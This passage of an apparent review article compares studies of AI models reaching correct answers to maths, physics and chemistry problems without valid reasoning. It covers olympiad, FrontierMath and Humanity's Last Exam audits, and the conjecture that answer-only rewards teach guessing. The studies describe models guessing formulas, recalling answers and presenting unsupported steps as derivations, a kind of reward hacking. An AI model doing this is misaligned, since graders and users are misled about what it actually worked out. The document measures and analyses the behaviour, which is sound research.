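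Accuracy generally improved with more attempts, whether measured by final answer alone or after the annotators had removed false positives. But the gap between the two measures remained, so choosing among more solutions did not eliminate false positives, even with a reward model.

Pass@k gave much higher scores than choosing one solution with the reward model, but it also had a much higher false-positive share. When the annotators removed the false positives, its advantage shrank considerably. This result is expected from the arithmetic of repeated attempts and agrees with the estimate for Minerva.

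Wang and colleagues also briefly examined a newer kind of model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes a long chain of thought before its final solution. The annotators found reasoning errors in only 2 (3%) of its 69 AIME solutions with correct answers. In both, the chain of thought was correct and the error appeared only in the final solution.

That 3% is not comparable with the 16% and 26% for the small Qwen models. For the other models, omitting an essential step was enough to make a solution a false positive, but the annotators did not apply that rule here. Many of the final solutions left out critical details, so the annotators could not easily verify the reasoning, and the count might have been much higher under the same rule.

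### Correct olympiad answers without a proof

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest shares of correct answers with invalid reasoning. It examined solutions from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training had rewarded correct final answers. Graduate students in mathematics with competition experience read the solutions, and different people reviewed each annotation over three rounds. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

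Of 146 problems that asked for a final answer, the models answered 80.1% correctly, but their reasoning was sound on only 39.7%. In other words, 59 of the 117 correct answers, or 50.4%, were false positives. The results varied by source:

| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Soundly reasoned | False-positive share | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% | 77% |
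| OpenMathReasoning, with problems from an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% | 85% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% | 42% |

(In their introduction, Guo and colleagues give 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws. In their results, 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, and the counts support that version.)

None of the 13 correct IMO answers was supported by a valid argument. With so few solutions, the true share of sound ones could still be as high as 25%. But IMO problems also differ from the others because contestants earn their points for a proof, and the answer itself may be a small number that is easy to guess, as in the problem about Turbo the snail.

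The implied g is about 80% on the two easier sets. It was about 3% for Minerva on MATH, and 6% and 10% for the two small Qwen models on AIME, even with the best of 256 attempts.

Luck cannot produce a success rate of 80% on problems like these. The models may have recalled some answers, since olympiad problems are widely available online. But many solutions were probably on the right track, with a gap or an invalid step that a strict marker would reject. False positives in this study are therefore often quite different from Minerva's calculation with the cubes.

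The error types are consistent with this interpretation. Guo and colleagues classified 59.8% of the flawed solutions as logical fallacies and 34.1% as guesses, meaning solutions that generalised from examples or otherwise jumped to a conclusion. Circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and calculation errors made up the remaining 6%. These percentages cover all flawed solutions, including those with wrong answers, so the proportion of guesses among those with correct answers could be higher or lower.

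The false-positive share is higher for the IMO than for the other two sets, even though the implied g is lower. The models' shortcuts worked less often on these problems, which were the hardest, but the models produced no valid solutions to them, so every correct answer was a false positive.

### Research-level problems

FrontierMath is harder than any of these benchmarks. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) describes a survey in which Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to examine 29 attempts at FrontierMath problems by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the model and supplied the raw chains of thought, so the mathematicians read the model's working, whereas the annotators in the DeepSeek test had judged a cleaned-up solution.

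Thirteen of the 29 attempts ended in a correct answer. The mathematicians rated how much each of these involved "cheesing", Epoch's term for essentially guessing an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. In one case, the model reached a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it.

A substantial minority of the 13 correct attempts at research-level problems involved cheesing. More than half received the top score, which meant no cheesing, so at most 6 (46%) involved any. The share was 100% for the IMO problems in Guo and colleagues' study.

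The two figures measure different things, though. Cheesing means departing from the intended reasoning, so it is closer to solution hacking than to a false positive. It might include a valid argument by an unintended route and exclude an honest mistake in the intended argument.

About 75% of the 29 chains of thought contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Even if all 16 unsuccessful attempts contained hallucinations, about 6 of the 13 correct attempts must have contained them too. A study that counted process errors would have flagged those correct attempts, whether or not the model had used a shortcut to reach the answer.

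One mathematician remarked that the model does not follow up a discovery "by trying to prove it". That is a serious shortcoming if the aim is to test whether a model can do mathematics as mathematicians do, but FrontierMath scores only the answer. The designers' precautions make lucky guesses unlikely, though a model can still reach the correct answer by relying on an unproved conjecture that happens to be true.

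The survey is also limited because Epoch did not have all of OpenAI's attempts at the problems, and Ho and colleagues did not prioritise checking whether the chains of thought faithfully reflect how the model reached its answers.

### Difficulty and what changes with it

Comparisons between benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of difficulty, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. For example, their answers take different forms, and some of their problems have been online for decades, which makes recall more likely. Either difference could change the false-positive share even if the problems were equally hard.

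Comparing levels within MATH is better than comparing different benchmarks, since all the problems come from high-school competitions and Minerva's developers used one model and one criterion throughout. However, their study had only about 20 correct solutions per level. Zheng and colleagues had far more, but they compared different benchmarks and counted process errors.

The usual ranking of benchmarks may not reflect what is hard for a model. One mathematician in Epoch's survey suggested that AI might find an olympiad problem for 8th graders, which needs a new idea, harder than an advanced calculation about curves over finite fields. If so, some research-level problems are easier for a model than their source implies, and a lower rate of cheesing on them would not be surprising.

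Readers may also judge solutions to hard problems differently from solutions to easy ones. The annotators in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed less often on olympiad problems. They had reference solutions, as did the annotators in Guo and colleagues' study. A reference solution helps a reader follow a difficult argument, but it may also make a valid but unfamiliar method look wrong. A long argument in an advanced field also has more places where a reader can miss an error, and the arcsine example shows that errors can go unnoticed even in school mathematics.

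All of these models are also old. Minerva solved little more than a quarter of MATH problems in a single attempt, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini date from early 2025. Stronger models solve more problems with valid reasoning, so the shares in these studies do not apply to current models.

How often experts find flawed reasoning behind correct answers depends heavily on their criterion. Two studies examined closely related models on competition problems with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues found errors in 3% of the correct AIME answers from a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but they found many solutions too incomplete to verify and counted only the errors they could see. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the ones before, and they rejected the reasoning behind 46% of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on the Chinese preliminary contest.

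## An audit of solutions from textbook problems to Humanity's Last Exam

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren et al., August 2026) studied much newer models than the expert readings did. Its audit covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and applies one criterion to problems of very different difficulty. The drawback is that AI judges, rather than people, assessed nearly all the solutions.

### How the audit worked

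The problems come in three tiers. The easy tier has textbook problems from SciBench, a set of college science exercises, and from the two lowest levels of MATH. The medium tier has competition problems from IMO-Bench, PHYBench and SciOlympiad, and the hard tier has questions from HLE. The easy tier has 603 solutions. The medium and hard tiers together have 3,528, from eleven models ranging from GPT-5.5 down to GPT-4.1, which Ren and colleagues included as a weak reference.

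Each model received a problem and an instruction to solve it step by step, with no mention of shortcuts. A language model then compared the final answer with the reference answer, accepting equivalent formulas and numbers within 5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged the reasoning separately. A solution counted as hacking if at least two of them classified it that way. No model judged its own solutions, so both of the other models had to classify those as hacking. The judges miss many of the hacks that experts find, so Ren and colleagues treat their ratios as lower bounds.

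Ren and colleagues test for solution hacking partly by checking whether the reasoning establishes the answer. A physics case and a mathematics case differ on this point.

The physics problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length, meaning that it would shrink to a point if nothing stretched it. The answer is a parabola, whereas a chain hanging from two points forms a curve called a catenary. One model got stuck on the tension, recalled the answer, and added a two-line justification. It received full credit.

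The derivation that the model skipped is short. Let m be the mass of rope between a given point and one end, and let r(m) be that point's position. Because the rope has no natural length, its tension is proportional to the local stretch, so the tension vector is k dr/dm for some constant k. The difference in tension between the two ends of a small piece must support its weight, so d²r/dm² is a constant vector pointing straight up. The horizontal position is therefore a linear function of m and the height is a quadratic function of m, so the rope forms a parabola.

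Ren and colleagues concluded that the model never carried out the derivation the problem was designed to elicit. The mathematics case is the search for the six consecutive primes. That search proves its answer but still counts as a hack under their test, so the hack ratio includes some solutions that are not false positives.

It also includes wrong answers, because the judges were told to assess only how a model solved the problem, not whether its answer was right.

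### The rise across the three tiers

| Tier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All subjects | Strongest models, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Medium | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Hard | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The hack ratio rises with each tier in every subject. In mathematics, almost all of the increase comes between textbook and competition problems.

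The last column is the fairest comparison across tiers because it covers only the strongest current version from each model family. The other columns include weak models in the medium and hard tiers, but only leading models attempted the easy tier, so part of the rise in those columns comes from the change of models.

It is also unclear which models those columns cover. The paper says they pool all eleven, but the numbers fit the six models in the original run better. The average hack ratio in mathematics is about 35% for all eleven, which is lower than the figure for either tier and so cannot be an average of the two. For the original six, it is about 41%. The five models Ren and colleagues added later mostly have lower hack ratios, so including them would lower the ratios for the upper tiers.

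#### Counting only correct answers

A wrong guess on a hard problem raises the hack ratio without earning any credit. Models get more answers wrong on hard problems, so the ratio could rise even if the reasoning behind their correct answers did not get worse.

The published figures imply that the judges flagged at most about 2.5% of correct answers on the easy tier. They flagged about 13 of the 603 solutions (2.2%), and accuracy was 89.1%, so the share would be 2.2/89.1 if every flagged solution had a correct answer. On what appears to be the medium and hard tiers combined, the flagged share of correct answers ranges from 8.2% to 44.1% depending on the model, and is about 19% when pooled across models.

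So the rise from textbook problems to harder ones also holds for correct answers. But the paper does not report the share separately for the medium and hard tiers, so the further increase in the hack ratio from 28.3% to 37.4% may come entirely from wrong answers.

A constant shortcut success rate can produce a rise of this size. Suppose a model validly solves 87% of the easy tier and gets 16% of the rest right by shortcuts. Its accuracy is then 89%, and 2.3% of its correct answers come from shortcuts, which is close to the limit for the easy tier. If it validly solves only 38% of a harder set and again gets 16% of the rest right by shortcuts, 21% of its correct answers come from shortcuts, which matches the figure for GPT-5.5 on the harder problems.

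#### Possible biases in the comparison

The audit may exaggerate the contrast between the tiers. Judges had to match their standard of rigour to the level of the problem, so they might accept a gap as routine in a textbook exercise but treat it as an unsupported claim in a competition solution. They also could not accept a solution that broke off early, which probably happens more often on hard problems.

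Faulty questions are another possible source of bias. Ren and colleagues' experts found that about 3% of the problems they sampled had a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions. In two cases, these defects caused the judges to flag an honest solution, because a model's attempts to solve an impossible problem can look like cheating.

Faulty questions may be much more common in HLE physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, had repeatedly got wrong. They kept only 116 of 202 HLE physics questions, and the model's average score rose from 47.3% on the original set to 78.7% on the corrected one. If the questions in Ren and colleagues' hard tier have similar faults, the models may have produced more valid solutions there than the audit recorded.

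### Why weak models have the highest shares

Ren and colleagues also break their results down by model. They describe this breakdown as covering the hard tier in the text, but all 3,528 solutions in the caption. The caption is probably right, because the overall hack ratio they report with the breakdown, 33.2%, lies between the ratios for the medium and hard tiers.

| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Hack ratio | Flagged share of correct answers | Implied g |
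|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 16% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 30.1% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 10% |
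| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5% |

The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the first two by treating derivation-adjusted accuracy as the share of problems that a model validly solves:

g = (accuracy − adjusted accuracy) / (1 − adjusted accuracy)

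For GPT-5.5, this is (0.481 − 0.380)/(1 − 0.380), or about 16%.

GPT-4.1 has the highest share of correct answers flagged as coming from shortcuts, at 44%, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5. Its share is high because it validly solves so few problems, even though its shortcuts succeed less than a third as often as GPT-5.5's. If its shortcuts succeeded as often as GPT-5.5's, its share would be about 73%, while GPT-5.5's share would fall to about 7% with GPT-4.1's shortcut success rate.

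Weaker models take more shortcuts. GPT-4.1 takes one on 64% of the problems it does not validly solve, compared with 28% for Qwen3.7-Max. Across models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between this rate and accuracy. But GPT-4.1's shortcuts lead to a correct answer only 7% of the time, compared with about 46% for Qwen3.7-Max. This difference in success outweighs the difference in how often the models take shortcuts, so g is higher for the stronger model.

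Stronger models may guess better, perhaps because they derive most of the answer and assert only the last step. They may also take shortcuts they do not need. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, solutions the judges flagged were slightly more likely to be correct than those they did not flag. If these models took shortcuts only on problems they could not otherwise solve, we would expect the flagged solutions to be correct less often.

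#### Comparing models in the audit

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest share of correct answers flagged, but the voting rule probably favours it. Gemini was one of the three judges and did not assess its own solutions, so both of the other judges had to agree to flag one. For models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough. The other judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, had the same advantage as Gemini.

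The number of missing responses also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no response to 22.7% of the problems because its reasoning ran too long, while Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 each gave none to 7.2%. Ren and colleagues think the missing responses make these three models' hack ratios too low, if anything. Small differences between models are therefore not very informative, but the gap between the weakest models and the rest is too large for these complications to explain.

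### Answers that are hard to guess

Ren and colleagues describe PHYBench as one of the hardest benchmarks in the audit, but its hack ratio is only 16%, compared with 42% for HLE mathematics. They suggest that the form of the answer may explain the difference. PHYBench asks for formulas. In one problem, a rope holds three identical balls together while a fourth rests on top, and the tension in the rope is P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball. A model can hardly find such an expression by trying candidates, as it could with whole numbers or a short list of compounds.

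HLE has more answers of the second kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which presents the exam, describes its questions as multiple-choice or short-answer, with solutions that are easy to verify. Easy verification mainly helps the grader, who has the reference answer, but a short answer also leaves fewer possibilities to guess from.

PHYBench and HLE mathematics differ in subject as well as in the form of the answer, and the subject may affect the hack ratio as much as the form does. PHYBench's hack ratio of 16% is typical of competition physics, which has a ratio of 15.9% in the medium tier. Within HLE, the ratio is also much lower for physics (26.9%) than for mathematics (41.3%).

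PHYBench may not be very hard either. Ansari and colleagues found that its original grader gave no credit to the answer P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. They corrected the grading and kept 87 of 100 sampled questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score rose from 46.5% to 89.9%, compared with 64.9% on the corrected HLE physics questions. If PHYBench is easier than the HLE physics questions, we would expect it to have a lower hack ratio from difficulty alone. But Ren and colleagues used their own grader, which accepted equivalent formulas, so these grading errors should not have made PHYBench look hard in their audit.

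The results by subject suggest that guessing works less well in physics. Ren and colleagues give separate figures for 1,008 medium- and hard-tier solutions by the three models on the judging panel:

| Subject | Hack ratio | Flagged share of correct answers | Share of hacks with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.4% | 21% | 34% |
| Chemistry | 19.1% | 16% | 32% |
| Physics | 10.1% | 5% | 14% |

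The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies. According to Ren and colleagues, many of the physics hacks state a wrong formula. This lowers the physics share, although the judges also miss more hacks in physics and chemistry than in mathematics.

Difficulty still seems to matter when the answer format stays roughly the same. Within each benchmark, the hack ratio was lower on easier problems. When Ren and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, the ratio rose with difficulty and then fell, but they consider this pattern misleading because answer format differs between benchmarks. The comparison within benchmarks is better evidence about difficulty than the comparison between tiers, though it used an earlier version of the audit with a single judge. Ren and colleagues describe the link between answer format and the hack ratio as suggestive and do not claim it is causal.

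### Which shortcuts the models took

The judges also assigned each hack to a category. The percentages below cover 682 flagged solutions, including those with wrong answers:

| Shortcut | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Extrapolating a pattern | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Guessing a formula | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
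| Guessing an answer | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

Most shortcuts in physics and chemistry rely on memory. In physics, a model typically states the crucial formula without deriving it. In chemistry, it recalls a compound and checks it against the data, as with the thallium salt.

Searching, enumeration and extrapolation together make up about a quarter of the hacks in mathematics but no more than 7% in the other two subjects. These methods need a target that a model can check with little computation, such as a whole number. They also include the most debatable cases, such as the prime search. Accepting every complete search as valid would probably not change the hack ratios much, because these methods are such a small part of all hacks.

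The "other" category, which includes solving an easier problem than the one given, is larger outside mathematics. Problems in those subjects more often describe a physical system that the model has to represent correctly.

The percentages are rough. In a test, an earlier judge agreed with the experts about the type of shortcut in only 48% of the solutions both had flagged.

### Newer versions of the same models

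Comparing successive versions of a model reduces the effect of differences between companies. Ren and colleagues did this for three model families on 289 of the medium- and hard-tier problems. For each family, a single judge from outside the family assessed all the versions, so the hack ratios can be compared within a family but not between families.

The ratio fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 39.1% for GPT-5.2 and 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Google's Gemini Pro models, it fell from 20.7% for version 2.5 to 14.9% for version 3 and 13.4% for version 3.1. For Anthropic's Claude Opus models, it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 43.2% for 4.6 and 20.4% for 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for 4.8. Opus 4.8 was also less accurate than 4.7, and the increase in the ratio appeared with every judge Ren and colleagues tried.

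In the main audit, Claude Opus 4.8 has almost twice the hack ratio of Claude Opus 4.7 (38.2% against 20.9%), but most of the increase comes from wrong answers. The flagged share of correct answers is only slightly higher (23.7% against 21.2%). Out of every 100 problems, Claude Opus 4.8 got about 8 right by shortcuts and Claude Opus 4.7 about 9, so the newer model's shortcuts led to a correct answer about half as often.

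A falling hack ratio can also be misleading, because the flagged share of correct answers may not fall with it. GPT-5.5 has a hack ratio of 22.0%, against 35.7% for GPT-5.2, but 21.0% of its correct answers were flagged, against 19.0% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's share may be too low, since two judges had to agree to flag its solutions. But the pattern is similar for DeepSeek's models, which were not on the panel. Between DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the hack ratio fell from 50.3% to 22.7%, while the flagged share of correct answers fell only from 28.8% to 23.9%. In both families, the newer model guesses less often, but its guesses are correct far more often.

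### Do rewards for correct answers cause hacking?

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches the reference. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this teaches models to hack. The reward does not depend on whether the model derived its answer, so a model that is stuck should always guess, because a guess might earn a reward and giving up never does. They have not tested this explanation and propose a controlled training experiment as the next step.

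Existing evidence supports part of the argument. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* identifies six recurring types of false positive in a small model trained on final answers. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the model trained this way had a higher share of false positives, but the difference was only three solutions.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked at what this kind of training does to a model's reasoning. They trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of task, rewarding only the final answer, and measured two things before and after:

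- Whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut off the reasoning at successive points and made the model answer at once. If the probability of its original answer hardly changed, the reasoning had made little difference.
- Whether the reasoning was enough to determine the answer. They removed the stated answer from the text and asked a second model to work it out, with and without the question. If it gave the same answer both times, the reasoning passed.

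Training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both were low after training, the model learned about as well when it trained without writing any reasoning.

So, as the conjecture assumes, a model can learn to give more correct answers without learning to reason its way to them. But Yu and colleagues did not check whether the reasoning was valid or count guesses, and their models are far smaller than those in the audit. The version comparisons are also inconclusive. Ren and colleagues think current training removes the most blatant hacking but not all of it, though the versions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward.

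Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that models invented references in 4.8% of cases before the later stages of training and 56.7% after them. He concludes that rewards may be responsible, but that the models could also just be following instructions to provide sources. Neither he nor Ren and colleagues changed the reward during training, which would be necessary to show that it causes the behaviour each studied.

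### Responses to the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit yet. Naboulsi discusses it as a related study and notes that it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He considers its validation stronger than his own because Ren and colleagues had 21 experts label solutions, whereas his study relied on one person. He also points out that Ren and colleagues did not check whether their judges' verdicts stay stable over time.

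In his view, both studies found that models misbehave more when it is harder to succeed legitimately. That agreement only weakly supports the audit, because inventing a reference is a very different failure from giving a correct answer without a derivation, and his models were smaller and open-weight.

The closest thing to a replication is the study by Yeadon and colleagues, who looked for process errors instead of shortcuts in answers to HLE physics questions. They found 24 solutions with a correct answer and an error in the reasoning. In 22 of them, the model still gave a valid argument for its answer.

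## Why two studies of Humanity's Last Exam report different shares

In the audit by Ren and colleagues, AI judges flagged 26.9% of solutions to HLE physics questions as solution hacking. Yeadon and colleagues studied some of the same models on HLE physics and found that 2 of 154 correct answers (1.3%) depended on a failed step. The two teams counted different things, in different solutions to different sets of questions, so the lower share isn't necessarily a counterexample to the idea that correct answers to hard problems often lack valid reasoning.

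### The physics questions and their labels

Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 HLE questions in physics and neighbouring subjects such as biophysics. They kept 79, after removing:

- 50 questions with images.
- 34 questions that were not exact-match, to make guessing harder.
- 45 questions that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, such as one asking for the exponents in a little-known theory.
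- 9 questions for a pilot study.
- 11 questions dropped during labelling, many because they had no single right answer. One asked for the fatigue life of a material, which depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question, 237 in all.

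Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after another exchange. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. He had to settle 16 of the 24 cases in which a correct answer came with an error, so the count of 24 relies heavily on his judgement.

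In 79% of the cases that both labelled, the physicists and the AI debate agreed on whether the solution contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues warn that the labelling process used the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss. GPT-5.5 also helped label its own solutions, which Ren and colleagues did not allow in their audit.

In the final labels, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no process error, 24 had a correct answer and a process error, and 83 had a wrong answer. So 15.6% of the solutions with correct answers contained a process error.

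### The 24 errors

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors by their role in the solution:

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory approach, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In an extra claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without changing the answer | 7 |
| In a load-bearing step | 2 |

One of the repaired errors occurred in a question about quantum channels, which describe how quantum systems change. The model initially wrote that a matrix had rank 1. Several steps later, it correctly identified the matrix as the d × d identity, which has rank d, and reached the correct result.

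In one case, the model made an error in an extra claim about a wave passing through a slab whose properties change over time. It treated the transmitted wave's wavelength as fixed, but the boundary fixes its frequency instead. The error affects the wave's phase, but the question asked only for its amplitude.

The seven calculation errors are more debatable. In the published example, the model used a wrong factor in each of two sums. Both sums were off by the same factor, either 1 or −1, so the mistakes cancelled when it combined them. The answer was right, but the model reached it through a false expression, so Mang and colleagues would probably reject the solution under their stricter definition. If the other six are similar, a strict marker would count 9 false positives among the 154 correct answers (5.8%) instead of 2.

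#### The two lucky answers

The two failures that matter most are on the questions about the violin mute and the number of eigenvalues below 14. The violin question asked which group of parameters the mute changes, and whether the resonance frequency in that group goes up or down. The model argued from the amplitude, although there is a short valid argument. A simple oscillator's frequency is proportional to √(k/m), where k is its stiffness and m its mass, so the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

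The correct count of eigenvalues is three: zero, about 11.79 and about 11.85. The model's false claim that the non-zero ones come in identical pairs happened to give the same count. If the question had used 11.8 as the threshold, the correct count would have been two, but the false claim could only have led to an answer of one or three.

Both questions passed the exact-match filter. But "up or down" has only two possible answers, and a count of eigenvalues is probably a small whole number, so removing multiple-choice questions did not remove every question that a model could answer correctly by luck.

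Two cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the labels are right, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 4.6%. Yeadon and colleagues collected the solutions in order to test AI judges, and they present these two as illustrations rather than as evidence of how often such cases occur.

### Why the audit's figure is so much higher

The hack ratio of 26.9% includes solutions with wrong answers. If we also count all solutions in the physics study, its share becomes larger than the hack ratio, because 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contain a process error, including all 83 with a wrong answer. Which study appears to show worse reasoning therefore depends on which solutions and flaws we count.

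Including GPT-4.1 also raises the audit's figure. Its hack ratio on competition and HLE physics problems combined is 43%, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5, 7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models in the physics study.

Ren and colleagues do not report how many of those three models' correct physics answers the judges flagged. They do report it for a similar group, with GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.5:

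| Physics solutions in the audit | Share flagged as hacking |
|---|---|
| HLE, strong and weak models, all answers | 26.9% |
| Competition and HLE, three strong models, all answers | 10.1% |
| Competition and HLE, three strong models, correct answers only | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest available comparison for the physics study's 1.3% (2 in 154). The published percentages fit 345 solutions, of which 97 had correct answers. The judges flagged 35 of the 345, and 5 of those had a correct answer. The difference between 5 in 97 and 2 in 154 could easily be due to chance.

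This comparison is inexact because it mixes competition problems with HLE questions, and HLE alone might have a higher share. The judges also missed about two-fifths of the physics hacks that experts identified, so the true share is probably above 5.2%.

#### The effect of accuracy

The models in the physics study answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for the three strong models in the audit. That difference alone should produce a lower false-positive share in the physics study, as the formula for final-answer accuracy shows.

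In the audit, 92 of the 345 physics solutions had a correct answer and no flag. Five of the other 253 also had correct answers, so the implied shortcut success rate, g, is about 2.0%. If g stayed at 2.0% and accuracy rose to 65%, about 1.1% of correct answers would come from shortcuts. At that rate, the physics study's 154 correct answers would include about 1.7 from shortcuts, and Yeadon and colleagues found 2.

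The match is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because it depends on only seven solutions and the two teams might not have flagged the same ones.

#### Differences in the questions

Defective questions probably explain part of the gap in accuracy. Ansari and colleagues found that many HLE physics questions are defective, and such questions can distort the count of false positives. For instance, if the reference answer is wrong, any solution that matches it is marked correct even though no valid argument can support that answer. Yeadon and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping ill-posed questions and correcting the reference answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept.

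Yeadon and colleagues' removal of recall questions matters because a judge looking for missing derivations may flag even legitimate recall. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on HLE questions that test knowledge, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions. They later lowered that figure by adjusting the judges' instructions. Some physics questions test knowledge too. Of the 144 text-only, exact-match questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed, 45 did not need several steps of reasoning. Ren and colleagues do not describe screening individual physics questions in a similar way.

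Answer format may have had a smaller effect. The physics study left out HLE's multiple-choice questions. It also required numerical answers to be as precise as the problem warranted, which is stricter than the audit's 5% tolerance. A rough guess was therefore more likely to get credit in the audit.

#### Numbered steps

Both teams asked for step-by-step solutions, but Yeadon and colleagues gave much more detailed instructions. They told the model to number its steps, limit each to one logical operation, and show all algebra and unit conversions. A model that follows these instructions has less room to skip a derivation, but it also writes more claims that could be false, so the prompt might reduce hacking and increase process errors. Neither team compared the two prompts on the same questions, so the size of either effect is unknown.

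### Unsupported claims

The main remaining disagreement is about true but unsupported claims. Such a claim is not a process error, but it is a hack if it replaces the derivation being tested.

This matters especially in physics, where most of the hacks in the audit involved guessing a formula. Both teams should object to a solution if the guessed formula is wrong, because the solution then contains a false claim, but only Ren and colleagues would object if the guess is right. In the hanging elastic rope problem, for example, Yeadon and colleagues would have found no error if the model's brief justification of the parabola contained nothing false.

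Some of the 130 solutions with a correct answer and no error could therefore be hacks. The label means only that nobody found a false statement in them, and the text may still not prove the answer. So 1.3% is best read as the share of correct answers whose solutions rely on a false step. The false-positive share could be higher because it also includes correct answers that the model asserted without justification.

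The two definitions may apply to entirely different solutions. The violin answer seems to rest on an honest mistake rather than a hack, while the five correct physics answers that the judges flagged might contain no false statements.

Ren and colleagues ran an AI checker that looks for false steps on 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions, all with correct answers. It found an error in about 85% of the hacked solutions and 53% of the clean ones. (They report that about 42% of the flagged solutions were hacks, but their counts imply 60%.) The checker's verdicts may be wrong, but the result suggests that hacking and process errors often occur together and that measuring one is not a good substitute for measuring the other.

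### Which definition to use

Every process error, including one that the model later corrects, matters to a student learning from a solution or to someone testing whether an AI judge can find mistakes. But 15.6% would be a misleading estimate of how many correct answers lack support, because at least 15 of the 24 errors had no effect on the argument for the answer.

Someone who needs to know whether a particular solution justifies its answer should look for false positives, which means checking for both missing and false steps. Neither team did exactly this. Solution hacking is the better criterion for an exam's designers, who want to know whether a high score shows the skill the questions were meant to test.

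### Labelling the same solutions

The clearest way to settle the disagreement would be to apply both definitions to the same solutions. Physicists could read the 154 correct solutions from the physics study and record whether each contains a false statement, whether its text supports the answer, and whether the model carried out the step the question was designed to test. If one definition still gave a higher share, differences in models, questions and prompts could not explain it.

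If the readers found hacking in only a few per cent of these solutions, the stronger models and the screening of questions would probably explain most of the gap with the audit. If they found it in 20%, the treatment of unsupported claims would matter much more than the comparison above suggests. Other researchers cannot run this check with the public data alone, because Yeadon and colleagues released their labels and code but not the solutions themselves.

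The effects of the models and the questions would have to be tested separately. Running GPT-4.1 on the 79 screened questions would show how much a weak model raises the share of correct answers that lack valid reasoning. Running the three strong models on the 45 questions removed for needing little reasoning would show how often readers mistake legitimate recall for hacking.

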